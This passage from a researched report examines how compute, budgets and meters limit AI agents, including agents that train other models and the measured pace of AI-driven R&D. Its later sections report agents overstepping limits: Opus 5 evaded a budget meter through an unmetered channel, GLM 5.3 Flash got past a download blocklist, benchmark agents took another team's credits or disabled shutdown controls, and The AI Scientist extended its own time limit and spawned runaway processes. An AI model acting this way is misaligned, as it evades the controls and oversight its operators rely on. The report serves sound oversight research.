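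### What the tools leave to the model

An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, but the model still has to decide what kind of problem it is facing, write the program and judge whether the result makes sense. It does this with the same layers and weights it would use without the interpreter. It can spend more tokens on planning, so the layer count isn't a strict limit on this work. However, giving scripts more processor time doesn't improve a bad plan.

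Zhang and colleagues' results on LongCoT-mini, a test of long problems whose parts depend on one another, are good evidence that framing the problem is a separate difficulty. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% with code and calls to other models, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints on how to break the problems down. On the mathematics problems, adding these tools without hints lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and the hints then raised it to 32.0%. The chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0% with the tools and no hints. The tools were the same in both subjects, so the most likely explanation is that the model could turn the chess problems into a program much more easily than the mathematics problems.

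A model can also fail when writing the program. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and Zhang and colleagues blame these for its drop on CodeQA from 66 with no calls to other models to 44 when calls could nest three deep. Every model in the chain could make the same kinds of mistake. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a partial replication with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, badly formatted output, long delays and "token explosions" with deeper nesting. GPT-5 did better, scoring 76 on OOLONG-Pairs with calls nested three deep, so the depth that helps depends on the model.

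The result is hard to judge because a wrong answer can look just like a right one. If the invoice agent's model wrote 999,999 instead of 1,000,000 in the loop, the program would print a different but equally plausible 27-digit number. The model can't check the number by redoing the work. It can run the loop for three updates and see whether the result is 458,330, but it has to come up with that test itself.

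In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues trained models to work out which player wins from positions on a 4×4 Go board. A model that wrote its whole search in one context named the right winner 96.9% of the time, but only 81.6% of its runs reached that answer through a valid search. A model of the same size that used a separate context for each part of the search produced a valid search in 96.9% of cases. Splitting up the work can therefore make it more reliable, at least when researchers train the model on examples of how to split it.

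Some judgements can't be written into a program. A script can list every pair of equal payments to the same supplier, but two equal payments to a landlord may be the rent for March and April. If another language model is used to decide whether they are duplicates, the judgement depends on that model's weights, layer count and context window.

### Is the computer part of the system?

Whether the million updates count as the agent's own serial computation depends on what is considered part of the agent. Two groups that measure opaque serial depth (the longest chain of computation without a readable step) have faced versions of this question.

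Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the effect of a lasting memory on opaque serial depth depends on whether people can read it. Written notes leave the depth unchanged. Stored internal vectors can let the hidden chain of computation continue from one request to the next, so a bound on the depth has to include the number of times the model runs or writes to memory.

If the 60-layer model, with a depth of 5,160 steps per pass by Redwood's measure, updates an unreadable memory a thousand times a day, the chain can grow by about five million steps daily. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect bounds of this kind to be too high to give any assurance. But a meter outside the model can count the writes, and a scheduler can cap them. The memory therefore makes the limit on hidden reasoning environmental rather than architectural, even though the agent hasn't run any code.

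Calling the depth unbounded is reasonable, because a plan could develop over weeks in a form that nobody can read. However, the word describes both a memory of sixteen numbers that changes once a week and one of millions of numbers that changes every second. Sheffield and colleagues also count unreadable memory toward depth, but they find slow loops somewhat less worrying and discuss an alternative definition that would ignore loops running only once a day or once a week.

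The label "readable" can also mislead. If a notes file contains only the millionth result, a reader can read its 27 digits but can't tell from them how they were computed.

Sheffield and colleagues' definition of an "AI system" includes an agent that summarizes its context, an agent that stores memories, and a swarm of agents that communicate with one another, but it explicitly excludes any human or computer that a model reaches through tool calls. The agent that ran the million updates therefore has the depth of a single forward pass, and it would have the same depth if it ran a billion.

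There is a good case for leaving the computer out. The measure is meant to track reasoning that people can't read, and anyone who reads the four-line program knows exactly what the processor did. If the computer counted, the depth of nearly every agent with an interpreter would depend mainly on the interpreter's timeout. The figure would no longer distinguish an ordinary transformer from a model that reasons in hidden vectors. A developer also couldn't calculate it before training, which is one of the main things Sheffield and colleagues want from it. Yang and colleagues make a similar choice when they compare ways of organizing agents, since they limit what each call may store but don't count computation inside a tool.

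A low depth can be mistaken for a limit on what the agent can get done. The computation available to an agent includes what the computer running its code can do, so the total depends on the timeout, the quota and the budget.

The exclusion also works less well when the program is hard to read. A script of a few lines can load another neural network, run it for a thousand hidden steps and print a single word. It is unclear whether that network belongs to the excluded computer or is another agent in the swarm. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the extra models are both, because the main model calls them through a Python function. The classification doesn't affect the depth as long as the models exchange ordinary text, since every message ends the hidden chain, but it would have a large effect if the program passed internal vectors from one model to the next.

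Depth also doesn't measure how many agents are working in parallel. A thousand agents that exchange vectors may have no more depth than one agent running for the same time, but they can do a thousand times as much hidden computation. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest a second figure, the largest total number of operations in any group of models that communicate without readable text. That would cover agents linked by vectors, but it would still leave open how to count a script that trains a new model and stores the results of thousands of updates in weights that nobody can read.

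## Agents that train other models

An agent with a code interpreter can also train another model. The new model has its own layer count and compute requirements, so its limits can differ from the agent's. Agents already train small models for narrow tasks, and they do a growing share of the work of developing their successors.

### Bottling

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) asked in *Agent in a Bottle* whether agents can "bottle" their own abilities, meaning turn them into something much cheaper to run. Suppose a shop wants to answer the same question about millions of product listings. A large language model can do this, but the cost grows with every listing. An agent could instead have the large model answer the question for a few thousand listings, train a small model on those answers, and use the small model for the rest.

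The researchers gave each agent a whole workload in one file, without the correct answers. There were three workloads:

- MAVE has 4.77 million pairs of a product listing and an attribute, such as material. The agent has to copy the attribute's value from the listing or report that the listing doesn't state one.
- ESCI has 2.62 million pairs of a search query and a product. The agent has to decide whether the product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant.
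- RAID has 5.62 million documents. The agent has to estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote each one.

Each agent had one A100 GPU, ten hours and five million tokens. Output tokens counted double, and cached input tokens counted as a tenth. The token budget covered the agent's own reasoning and any calls its scripts made to the same model. The agent could check its remaining time and tokens at any point, and the harness ended the run when either ran out.

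Five million tokens is about one token per listing in MAVE, so an agent can't consider each listing itself. When the researchers used the same budget only for labelling, it covered 12,765 listings at about 390 tokens each, or 0.3% of the workload. Something other than the agent's own model has to handle nearly all the rest.

### What the token budget leaves out

Sonthalia and colleagues call the finished program or model an artifact and divide the token cost of N items into two parts:

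C = C_build + c_exec(x₁) + … + c_exec(x_N)

C_build is the number of tokens the agent uses for exploring, labelling, training and checking. The other terms, c_exec, are the tokens the artifact uses on each item by calling the agent's model, as a script does when it sends difficult listings back to that model. A small model running on the GPU makes no such calls, so its c_exec is zero, as it was for almost every artifact in the experiments.

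The artifact still uses computing power. During the test, its running time counts toward the ten-hour limit, so if the agent spends half the time building, the artifact has to process about 265 MAVE listings per second. After the test, neither limit applies. Suppose the invoice agent spends its two dollars building a model that finds duplicate payments, and the company installs it. A year later the model has checked ten million payments, but the agent's bill is still two dollars because its budget doesn't cover running the model after installation.

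This is a modest version of the proxy agent that Omohundro described, though here the company asked for it. The artifact does nothing until a person or program runs it. To limit its use, a company needs to set a quota on the machines where it runs and end any process that the agent left behind.

The budget also doesn't count computation done before the run. Agents could download small models whose training had taken far more than ten hours on one GPU. Sonthalia and colleagues tried to block models trained on the benchmarks' answers, but GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got one anyway. It found Hugging Face blocked, so it went to a mirror site and knowingly downloaded a detector trained partly on RAID. The researchers then extended the blocklist and replaced that run with a new one.

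### How well the agents did

Sonthalia and colleagues tested ten models twice on each workload. In the table, MAVE and ESCI scores have a maximum of 1, and a RAID score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The overall figure shows how much of the gap between uninformative and perfect answers the model closed, on average.

| Model | MAVE | ESCI | RAID | Overall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
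| Claude Opus 5 | 0.461 | 0.499 | 0.713 | 42% | $29.02 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.336 | 0.472 | 0.742 | 39% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.292 | 0.375 | 0.822 | 39% | $6.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.184 | 0.198 | 0.500 | 6% | $11.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.001 | 0.248 | 0.544 | 5% | $0.22 |

In the best results, Opus 5 kept over 95% of the score it gets on MAVE when it answers about each listing directly, for $31 instead of an estimated $27,914. On ESCI it kept 82% at about 1/657 of the cost. These costs seem to cover only tokens. If the GPU rents for $1.50 an hour, ten hours would add $15, which would reduce the ESCI saving to about 420-fold and make the GPU by far the largest expense for GLM 5.3 Flash.

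Most runs did much worse. In 48 of the 60, the artifact scored below the 95% confidence interval for the same model answering directly. A fixed script with no agent did better than 31 of the runs. The script spent the five million tokens on labels from GLM 5.3 Flash and trained two small models on those labels with standard settings.

Some agents managed their token budgets badly. The harness stopped 21 runs for using up their tokens, and eight of those had not produced the required output. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should monitor the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of examples and soon used up the rest of its tokens. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, read the first 49 lines of a file, concluded that there were no more, and finished with almost 4.95 million tokens unspent.

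The researchers repeated the 21 stopped runs with the same stated budget but did not enforce it. Opus 5's average on RAID rose from 0.713 to 0.929, higher than its score when answering directly. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its MAVE score. But 47 of the 60 runs still fell short of the model's direct answers, so the token cap explains only some of the failures. With two runs per model and task, small differences between models mean little.

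Bottling increases total computation but not serial depth, because the listings don't depend on one another. For more depth, the agent would have to design a deeper model and get enough compute to train it. Experiments on self-improvement often don't allow this. For instance, *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets agents fine-tune a given model and rewrite its harness, but not change its layers.

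### Work on successor models

AI companies have the compute to train deeper models, and their agents now do much of the work. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, which introduced a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

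In the measure described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL5, it would find the problem, decide what to do, and build, test and deploy the solution without anyone's involvement. Anthropic reported no AL5 work in any area it measured.

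Anthropic compiled the figure from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes two of the company's caveats: there is no standard method for such measurements, and using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks. More fundamentally for the question of limits, a share of tasks doesn't show who makes the important decisions. For example, an agent could lead hundreds of data-cleaning jobs while a person spent an afternoon choosing the model's number of layers.

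Counting lines of code has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. That code might include the line that sets a model's layer count, even if a person chose the number.

The June report also describes a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up, so the comparison between models is more informative than the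 size of any one result.

Even a much smaller gain on real training code would matter, because a GPU quota limits chip time rather than the amount of training done. If an agent made the code run twice as fast, it could train a model with about twice as many layers on the same data, without changing the quota or how usage is measured.

Choosing what to build is harder to automate. In another project in the June report, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of a measured performance gap, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

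Anthropic also looked at research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, gave Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's in 64% of these 129 cases. In 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the same judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching mistakes without yet being better than people at deciding where research should go.

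### Evidence on acceleration

Faster development would be indirect evidence that agents have a real effect on their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside attempt to measure any speedup. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about eleven weeks.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate from benchmark scores that progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.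 It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as highly uncertain. The researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and fully autonomous AI work was not yet the main source of progress.

There are good reasons to doubt that this doubling will last. METR itself pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts the faster estimate but concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Employees estimated that AI made them up to twelve times as productive, but METR considered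 this very weak evidence because the estimates came from informal polls and a speed-up for one person isn't the same as a speed-up for the company.

The speed-up could also be underestimated. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. On balance, the evidence for a substantial speed-up over the past year is fairly strong, but one year is too short to establish that the speed-up will continue.

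Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell whether any of the gain comes from agents' ideas about architecture, or all of it from faster code, better data and more experiments.

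### Whose limit changes

An agent cannot change its own architectural limit by designing a successor. At most, it can hand work to the new model once someone has trained that model and made it available.

An agent that trains another model can somewhat influence that model's compute limit. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare a 60-layer design with a 90-layer one, or with a looped model whose loop count an operator could raise later. The agent writes the code, runs the trials and recommends 90 layers. The researcher agrees, and a manager grants the GPUs. The agent's work helped raise the limit, but the researcher or the manager could have refused.

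That refusal protects less if people can't check the work. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. A reviewer who approves every recommendation unread leaves the choice of layer count to the agent, even though the agent's formal permissions haven't changed. A developer who wants to control the layer count would do better to have people approve it separately than to rely on general code review.

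To show that agents have more than this influence, a company would need records of particular design decisions, including who proposed a change to the layers, loops or memory, who tested it, and whether a person had a real opportunity to reject it. A case in which an agent chose the architecture and started a large training run without anyone approving the compute would be much stronger evidence than a higher percentage of AI-led tasks. To support a claim of recursive self-improvement, the company would also have to show that the successor is better than its predecessor at improving the next model when both have the same compute and human help. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, which might let them check such records even if the public can't.

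## Budgets metered by a separate service

An agent that trains models or runs large experiments needs machines that someone else pays for. The operator can cap its spending by putting a meter between the agent and those machines. For example, the five paid services in RSIGym, the environment in which Meng and colleagues study agents that improve other models, share one meter.

### From request to refusal

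The agent in RSIGym works in a container, an isolated software environment, with a CPU but no GPUs. Remote services train and run models, provide access to frontier models, evaluate results and supply temporary computers. The platform keeps the passwords for the companies behind these services, and the agent has only a key for its own run. An authorization service stores that key's budget and permissions.

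Every paid request follows the same steps:

1. The agent sends the request with its key.
2. The service that receives it asks the authorization service whether the key permits the request and whether any money is left.
3. If so, the service does the work.
4. When the work ends, the service reports the cost, and the authorization service records it in a ledger and lowers the balance.
5. Once the balance is gone, the services refuse anything that costs money, and the platform stops any training run in progress.

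The authorization service is the meter. The other services do the scheduler's job, because they carry out the work or refuse it.

Each call also returns its cost, and the agent can look up its balance at any time. The agent can therefore plan around its budget, as Foster wants, but enforcement doesn't depend on that planning. The ledger takes its costs from the services, so it stays correct even if the agent miscounts its spending.

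The meter measures training, model calls and rented computers in the same unit, dollars. A dollar budget limits computation only indirectly, because if the price of running a model halves, the same budget buys twice as much computation.

### Overrunning a budget with parallel jobs

When a service records usage only after a job finishes, jobs that are still running haven't reduced the balance yet. Agents in RSIGym, like most agents with a command line, can start several jobs at once, which could together exceed the budget.

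Suppose a meter follows the steps above, and an agent has spent $460 of a $500 budget. Within a minute it submits four jobs that will cost $30 each. The recorded balance is $40 at every check, so all four jobs start. They cost $120 in total, which brings the agent's spending to $580.

Requiring enough money for the whole job before it starts would not help, since $40 covers any one of them. If up to n jobs run at once and each costs at most c dollars, this stricter check still allows an overrun of up to (n − 1) × c. At $30 per job, that is $90 for four jobs and $2,970 for a hundred. Checking only that some money is left allows an overrun of almost n × c.

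The usual remedy is to reserve the cost of each job before it runs, as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. The meter accepts a new job only if its maximum cost, plus the money already spent and the money reserved for other jobs, fits within the budget.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jobs | $460 | $0 | $40 |
| First job reserves $30 and starts | $460 | $30 | $10 |
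| Second job asks for $30, and the meter refuses | $460 | $30 | $10 |
| First job finishes and costs $22 | $482 | $0 | $18 |

This works only if the meter checks the balance and makes the reservation in a single step. Otherwise it could approve two jobs against the same $40 before reserving the money for either. The meter must also stop a job that reaches its reserved maximum. That is easy for a single model call, where the maximum is the known cost of the prompt plus the reply's token limit times the price per token.

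Reserving money can block jobs that the budget could cover. If the four jobs had needed only $5 each, the agent would still have had to run them one at a time, and the meter would have rejected the fourth because only $25 would have been left for a $30 reservation.

The service can charge for a long training run as it progresses. If three runs each cost $12 an hour and report every five minutes, they cost $3 in total between reports, so they can overrun the budget by about $3 at most. Stopping them may still waste most of the money spent if none has saved a usable model.

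### Five places to put a cap

A cap can be placed closer to the agent or further away. The table lists caps from easiest to hardest to change, assuming an ordinary setup.

| Where the cap is | What the agent would need in order to change or exceed it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the prompt | Nothing, since it can simply keep working | Nothing enforces it |
| A counter in the agent's own process | Permission to edit or restart the program it runs in | Agents that write code often have this permission |
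| A separate service | Administrator access to that service | It covers only requests that go through it |
| The provider's account | The account owner's login or authority to make payments | It can't distinguish between agents that share the account |
| The hardware | Physical access, or control of the chip's built-in software | It covers only those chips |

Whether a separate service gives more protection than a local counter depends on who has access to what. It gives no more if its administrator password is in a file that the agent can read.

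An account limit covers everything the provider charges to the account, including spending that the operator's own meter missed. But if twenty agents share the account, the limit can't hold each one to $500, and one runaway agent can use up the others' credit. An operator can combine the two by setting a limit of $500 per run at the service and $10,000 on the account, which caps the loss at $10,000 if the service fails.

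The number and speed of the chips limit only how fast an agent can compute. Limiting its total computation without setting a deadline requires counting operations, which a chip could do itself. After a set number of operations, the chip could stop until it received a new licence with the owner's digital signature, which an agent couldn't produce without the owner's secret key.

A hardware meter's count of operations would be very hard to falsify, but it would not distinguish operations spent on the assigned task from those spent on something else. Hardware meters therefore suit an owner who wants to limit a whole cluster better than a company that wants to cap one agent's spending at two dollars.

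### A channel that the meter did not cover

Meng and colleagues give each run a $500 budget for the platform's services and bill the agent's own thinking separately. In one run, Claude Opus 5 discovered it could use the access meant for its own thinking to call other models. It checked its balance before and after these requests and found no change.

A second AI agent monitoring the runs live reported this, and the researchers stopped the run. By then Opus 5 had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents at list prices. Meng and colleagues call this a budget hack and left the run out of their results.

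The budget stayed at $500, and the ledger was accurate for everything it covered. The agent could get around the limit because its own model calls weren't charged to the budget. Charging those calls to the same budget would have helped, as would restricting the agent's model access to the one model it runs on. More protection for the authorization service would have made no difference.

The agent's motive is unclear. The run had only just started, so it was not short of money. The experiment allowed it to use only Opus 5 to generate training data, and it tried about 14 models through the unmetered channel, so it may have wanted access to the other models. But its repeated balance checks suggest that avoiding the charge was at least part of the motive.

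### Overspending a stated budget

A budget stated in the prompt works only if the agent keeps to it. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) studied this at Apple in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, using two small Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

Most of the tests used AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, such as a music player or a payment service. The budget limited the number of steps (one block of code each), the number of calls to the apps, or the number of tokens the agent wrote. The prompt stated the budget, and the agent learned after every step how much remained. During the tests, nothing stopped an agent that exceeded its budget. Each budget was tested in 672 attempts, four at each of 168 tasks.

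Without further training, the larger model solved the task within a 36-step budget 37% of the time, and the smaller one 19%. Under token budgets, the larger model finished within the limit in fewer than half of its attempts. Training that rewarded only success at the task improved the results, but the trained agents used about the same amount whatever budget the prompt stated.

Lamb and colleagues set budgets at six percentiles, from the 1st to the 90th, of what the models trained only for success usually spent. To stay within the lowest budget, such a model had to spend less than it normally did in 99% of its attempts. Overspending at that level shows only that the agent failed to change how it worked, not that it deliberately disregarded the limit.

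Lamb and colleagues then compared ten ways of making the training depend on the budget. With any of the three rewards below, an agent that stays within its budget gets 1 for solving the task and 0 for failing. The rewards differ when an agent overspends, for example by using 30 steps on a budget of 20:

| Reward | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.54 | −0.46 |

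Sigmoid-Gate lowers the reward gradually once spending exceeds the budget. The reward is then R + 1 − 2σ(2(x − 1)), where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, x is spending divided by the budget (1.5 here), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The penalty starts at 0 when spending equals the budget and approaches 1 as spending grows.

Agents trained with the better rewards kept to their budgets more often and solved more tasks within them. The improvement carried over to budgets they had not trained on and to a different set of personal-assistant tasks. Gate-Neg generally gave the best compliance, but its success rate within the budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 for Gate. Gate-Neg gives an agent a higher reward for failing within its budget than for succeeding just outside it, which would explain the lower success rate. Dual, which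 penalizes both how often agents exceed their budgets and by how much, had the smallest average gap, at 2.9 points.

Cutting off every training attempt at the limit worked less well, with a gap of 7.6 points. An agent trained this way never exceeds its budget, so it can't learn from doing so, and its training record is no evidence that it would stop by itself. A company that has always kept its agents behind a hard cap therefore can't assume that they would stay within a limit stated only in a prompt.

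With a budget of ten steps, the trained agents also made more calls to the apps per step, about 1.9 compared with about one for agents trained only for success. This was legitimate, because the prompt had advised them to combine calls. But it means that a cap on steps only loosely limits work, since ten steps can contain 19 calls or many more.

The ranking of the rewards is uncertain because most comparisons rest on one training run each, and three runs with one of the weaker rewards differed by about ten points at some budgets. The general result is better supported, though larger models might keep to a stated budget better than these did. No reward produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still needs a cutoff.

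### Stopping with money left

Many agents never reach their caps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked it to write its own paper on each. For each one, it had $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for GPUs and, after an extension, six days. The original papers' authors reviewed the results.

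Both agents could check their remaining money and time at any point, and their instructions encouraged them to use what was left. One spent just over a third of the $3,000 and the other about 40%. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The original authors rejected both papers.

Kirgis and colleagues think the agents don't understand how much they can do in a few hours. A person with seven hours left might manage one careful revision, while an agent can read and edit the paper hundreds of times. This is plausible but hard to test with two runs. The agents may also have run out of ideas, since both had settled on a direction early and answered criticism mostly by adding caveats.

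GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. On one of the same questions, it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The difference may have come partly from the harness, which restarted GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it stopped with budget remaining, whereas Opus 4.8 could end its work early.

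RSIGym offers a broader comparison of six agents, each given five runs with a budget of $500 per run. In each run, the agent tried to improve a small model on a different benchmark. The score is how much of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result the agent closed, on average.

| Agent | Spent, out of $2,500 | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76% | 0.48 |
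| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 44% | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 54% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34% | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6% | 0.21 |

GPT-6 Sol stopped too soon. On two benchmarks, it submitted a system without completing a single test of it. But spending doesn't explain the ranking among the top four, and leaving money unspent isn't necessarily a mistake. When Meng and colleagues repeated four runs with $1,000 each, three scores improved, two of them only slightly, and no agent spent the full amount.

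In the fourth run, on a test of command-line work, Opus 5 spent $440 (88%) of the smaller budget and $869 (87%) of the larger one, and did worse with the larger budget. This is only one pair of runs, but it suggests that a cap can influence how much an agent spends even if the agent never reaches it. Raising a cap that no agent has reached may therefore still increase the operator's bill.

### When the limit blocks the task

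An agent with money left has little reason to look for more. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests what agents do when a rule or a shortage hinders their work. Each of its seven office-like tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team lacks credits, and the agent can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a GPU job before a deadline and can use a higher-quota account it hasn't been assigned. Other shortcuts include disabling shutdown controls and leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

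Each task came in eight versions, and ten models tried every version three times, for 168 samples per model. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 samples, or 5.1%. The two Gemini models had the highest rates, 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 16.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut, and none of the other six models exceeded 6.5%.

A model that scores zero in 168 samples may still take such shortcuts up to about 1.8% of the time, assuming the samples were independent. At that rate, a company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day could see 180 cases daily.

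The conditions made a large difference. The counts below follow from the total and the changes that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 samples | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| Same, critical and with existential language | 3 | 1.4% |
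| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect. In the other versions, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always by the official route, so they rarely needed the shortcut. Telling them success was critical made no difference. The headline rate includes 18 cases in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it isn't purely a measure of disobedience.

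Agents usually tried to follow the rules first. An audit of the logs confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of them the agent had first tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened a document stating the rule. In one blocked version of the credits task, GLM-5.1 cut the service's running costs as far as it safely could but was still 500 credits short. It then took 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

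The benchmark provides less evidence about compute quotas than about budgets and shutdown controls. Three tasks, including the one about credits, account for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four tasks, including the one about GPU quotas, account for the remaining 13 cases in 960 samples. The tasks are also short simulations, and an agent might behave differently in a real company.

### Resisted, ignored or not reached

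Apple's agents ignored their budgets or failed to plan around them, but they had no need to resist because nothing stopped them. The agents that left half their money unspent are not evidence of obedience either, because they never reached their caps.

The blocked tasks in Instrumental Choices come closest to showing resistance, since agents broke a rule to get what they needed. But the obstacle was mostly a written policy, so the 17.6% rate measures willingness to break a rule rather than ability to bypass a meter. GLM-5.1 could move the credits because the transfer tool accepted the request. A service that required proof of finance's approval would have refused it, and the benchmark doesn't measure what the agent would have tried next.

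The difference between useful and useless shortcuts, 17 cases against 1, fits Omohundro's argument that agents acquire resources because resources help them reach their goals. But these agents took what one assigned task required, which is much narrower than a general drive to acquire resources. The logs contained no sign of planning beyond the task.

A generous budget does not guarantee that an agent will comply with spending limits. In the Opus 5 run in RSIGym, the agent went around an enforced meter with nearly $500 still available. A better test would set an enforced cap too low for the task and record what the agent does after the first refusal.

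Operators can also make resistance less likely by giving agents an official way to report that they can't continue. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took shortcuts on blocked tasks 13 times out of 18 without this option and 4 times out of 18 with it. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. For a budget, the equivalent of the reporting option would be a way to ask a person for more money.

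## The AI Scientist and a time limit in editable code

In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a research agent called The AI Scientist and mentioned that the agent had tried to extend its own time limit. The case became a popular example of an AI system trying to get more compute. But the time limit may have been in a file that the developers had told the agent to edit, unlike RSIGym's meter, which is on a service that the agent can't edit.

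### The task and the files

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does machine-learning research from start to finish. It begins with a small working experiment, such as a script that trains a transformer on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. A language model proposes a variation, changes the code to test it, runs the experiments and writes a paper, all for about $15.

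The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, edited the code through an assistant called Aider. With the best models of the time, Aider solved 18.9% of the real software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench, so these agents were weak programmers by current standards.

The system could rewrite both the experiment script and the plotting script. A harness ran the experiment script after each change. If the script crashed or ran out of time, the harness returned the error to Aider, which could fix the code and try again up to four times. Each idea could have up to five experiments. If every attempt had its own two-hour limit, one idea could use up to 50 hours, so the limit did little to restrict total computation.

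### Three incidents

In the best-known incident, when some experiments ran out of time, the system tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes that two members of the original team helped write, reports that in one case the system changed the limit from two hours to four. A screenshot shows the model explaining that run 2 had timed out after 7,200 seconds, so the script needed a higher limit or some way to handle timeouts.

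In another run, the system added a command to the experiment script that started the script again. The system explained that this would start the next experiment automatically when the current one finished. But every copy started another, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in.

In a third run, the system saved a copy of the model it was training after every update, and the copies took up nearly a terabyte. Lu and colleagues don't mention any storage limit that this exceeded, but they recommend having one.

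They also wrote that the code had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that little separated the agent's programs from the rest of the machine. Dharna and colleagues instead describe a "controlled sandbox". The 2024 description is probably more reliable, because it was written at the time and helps explain how the processes and files accumulated unchecked.

### "Its own code"

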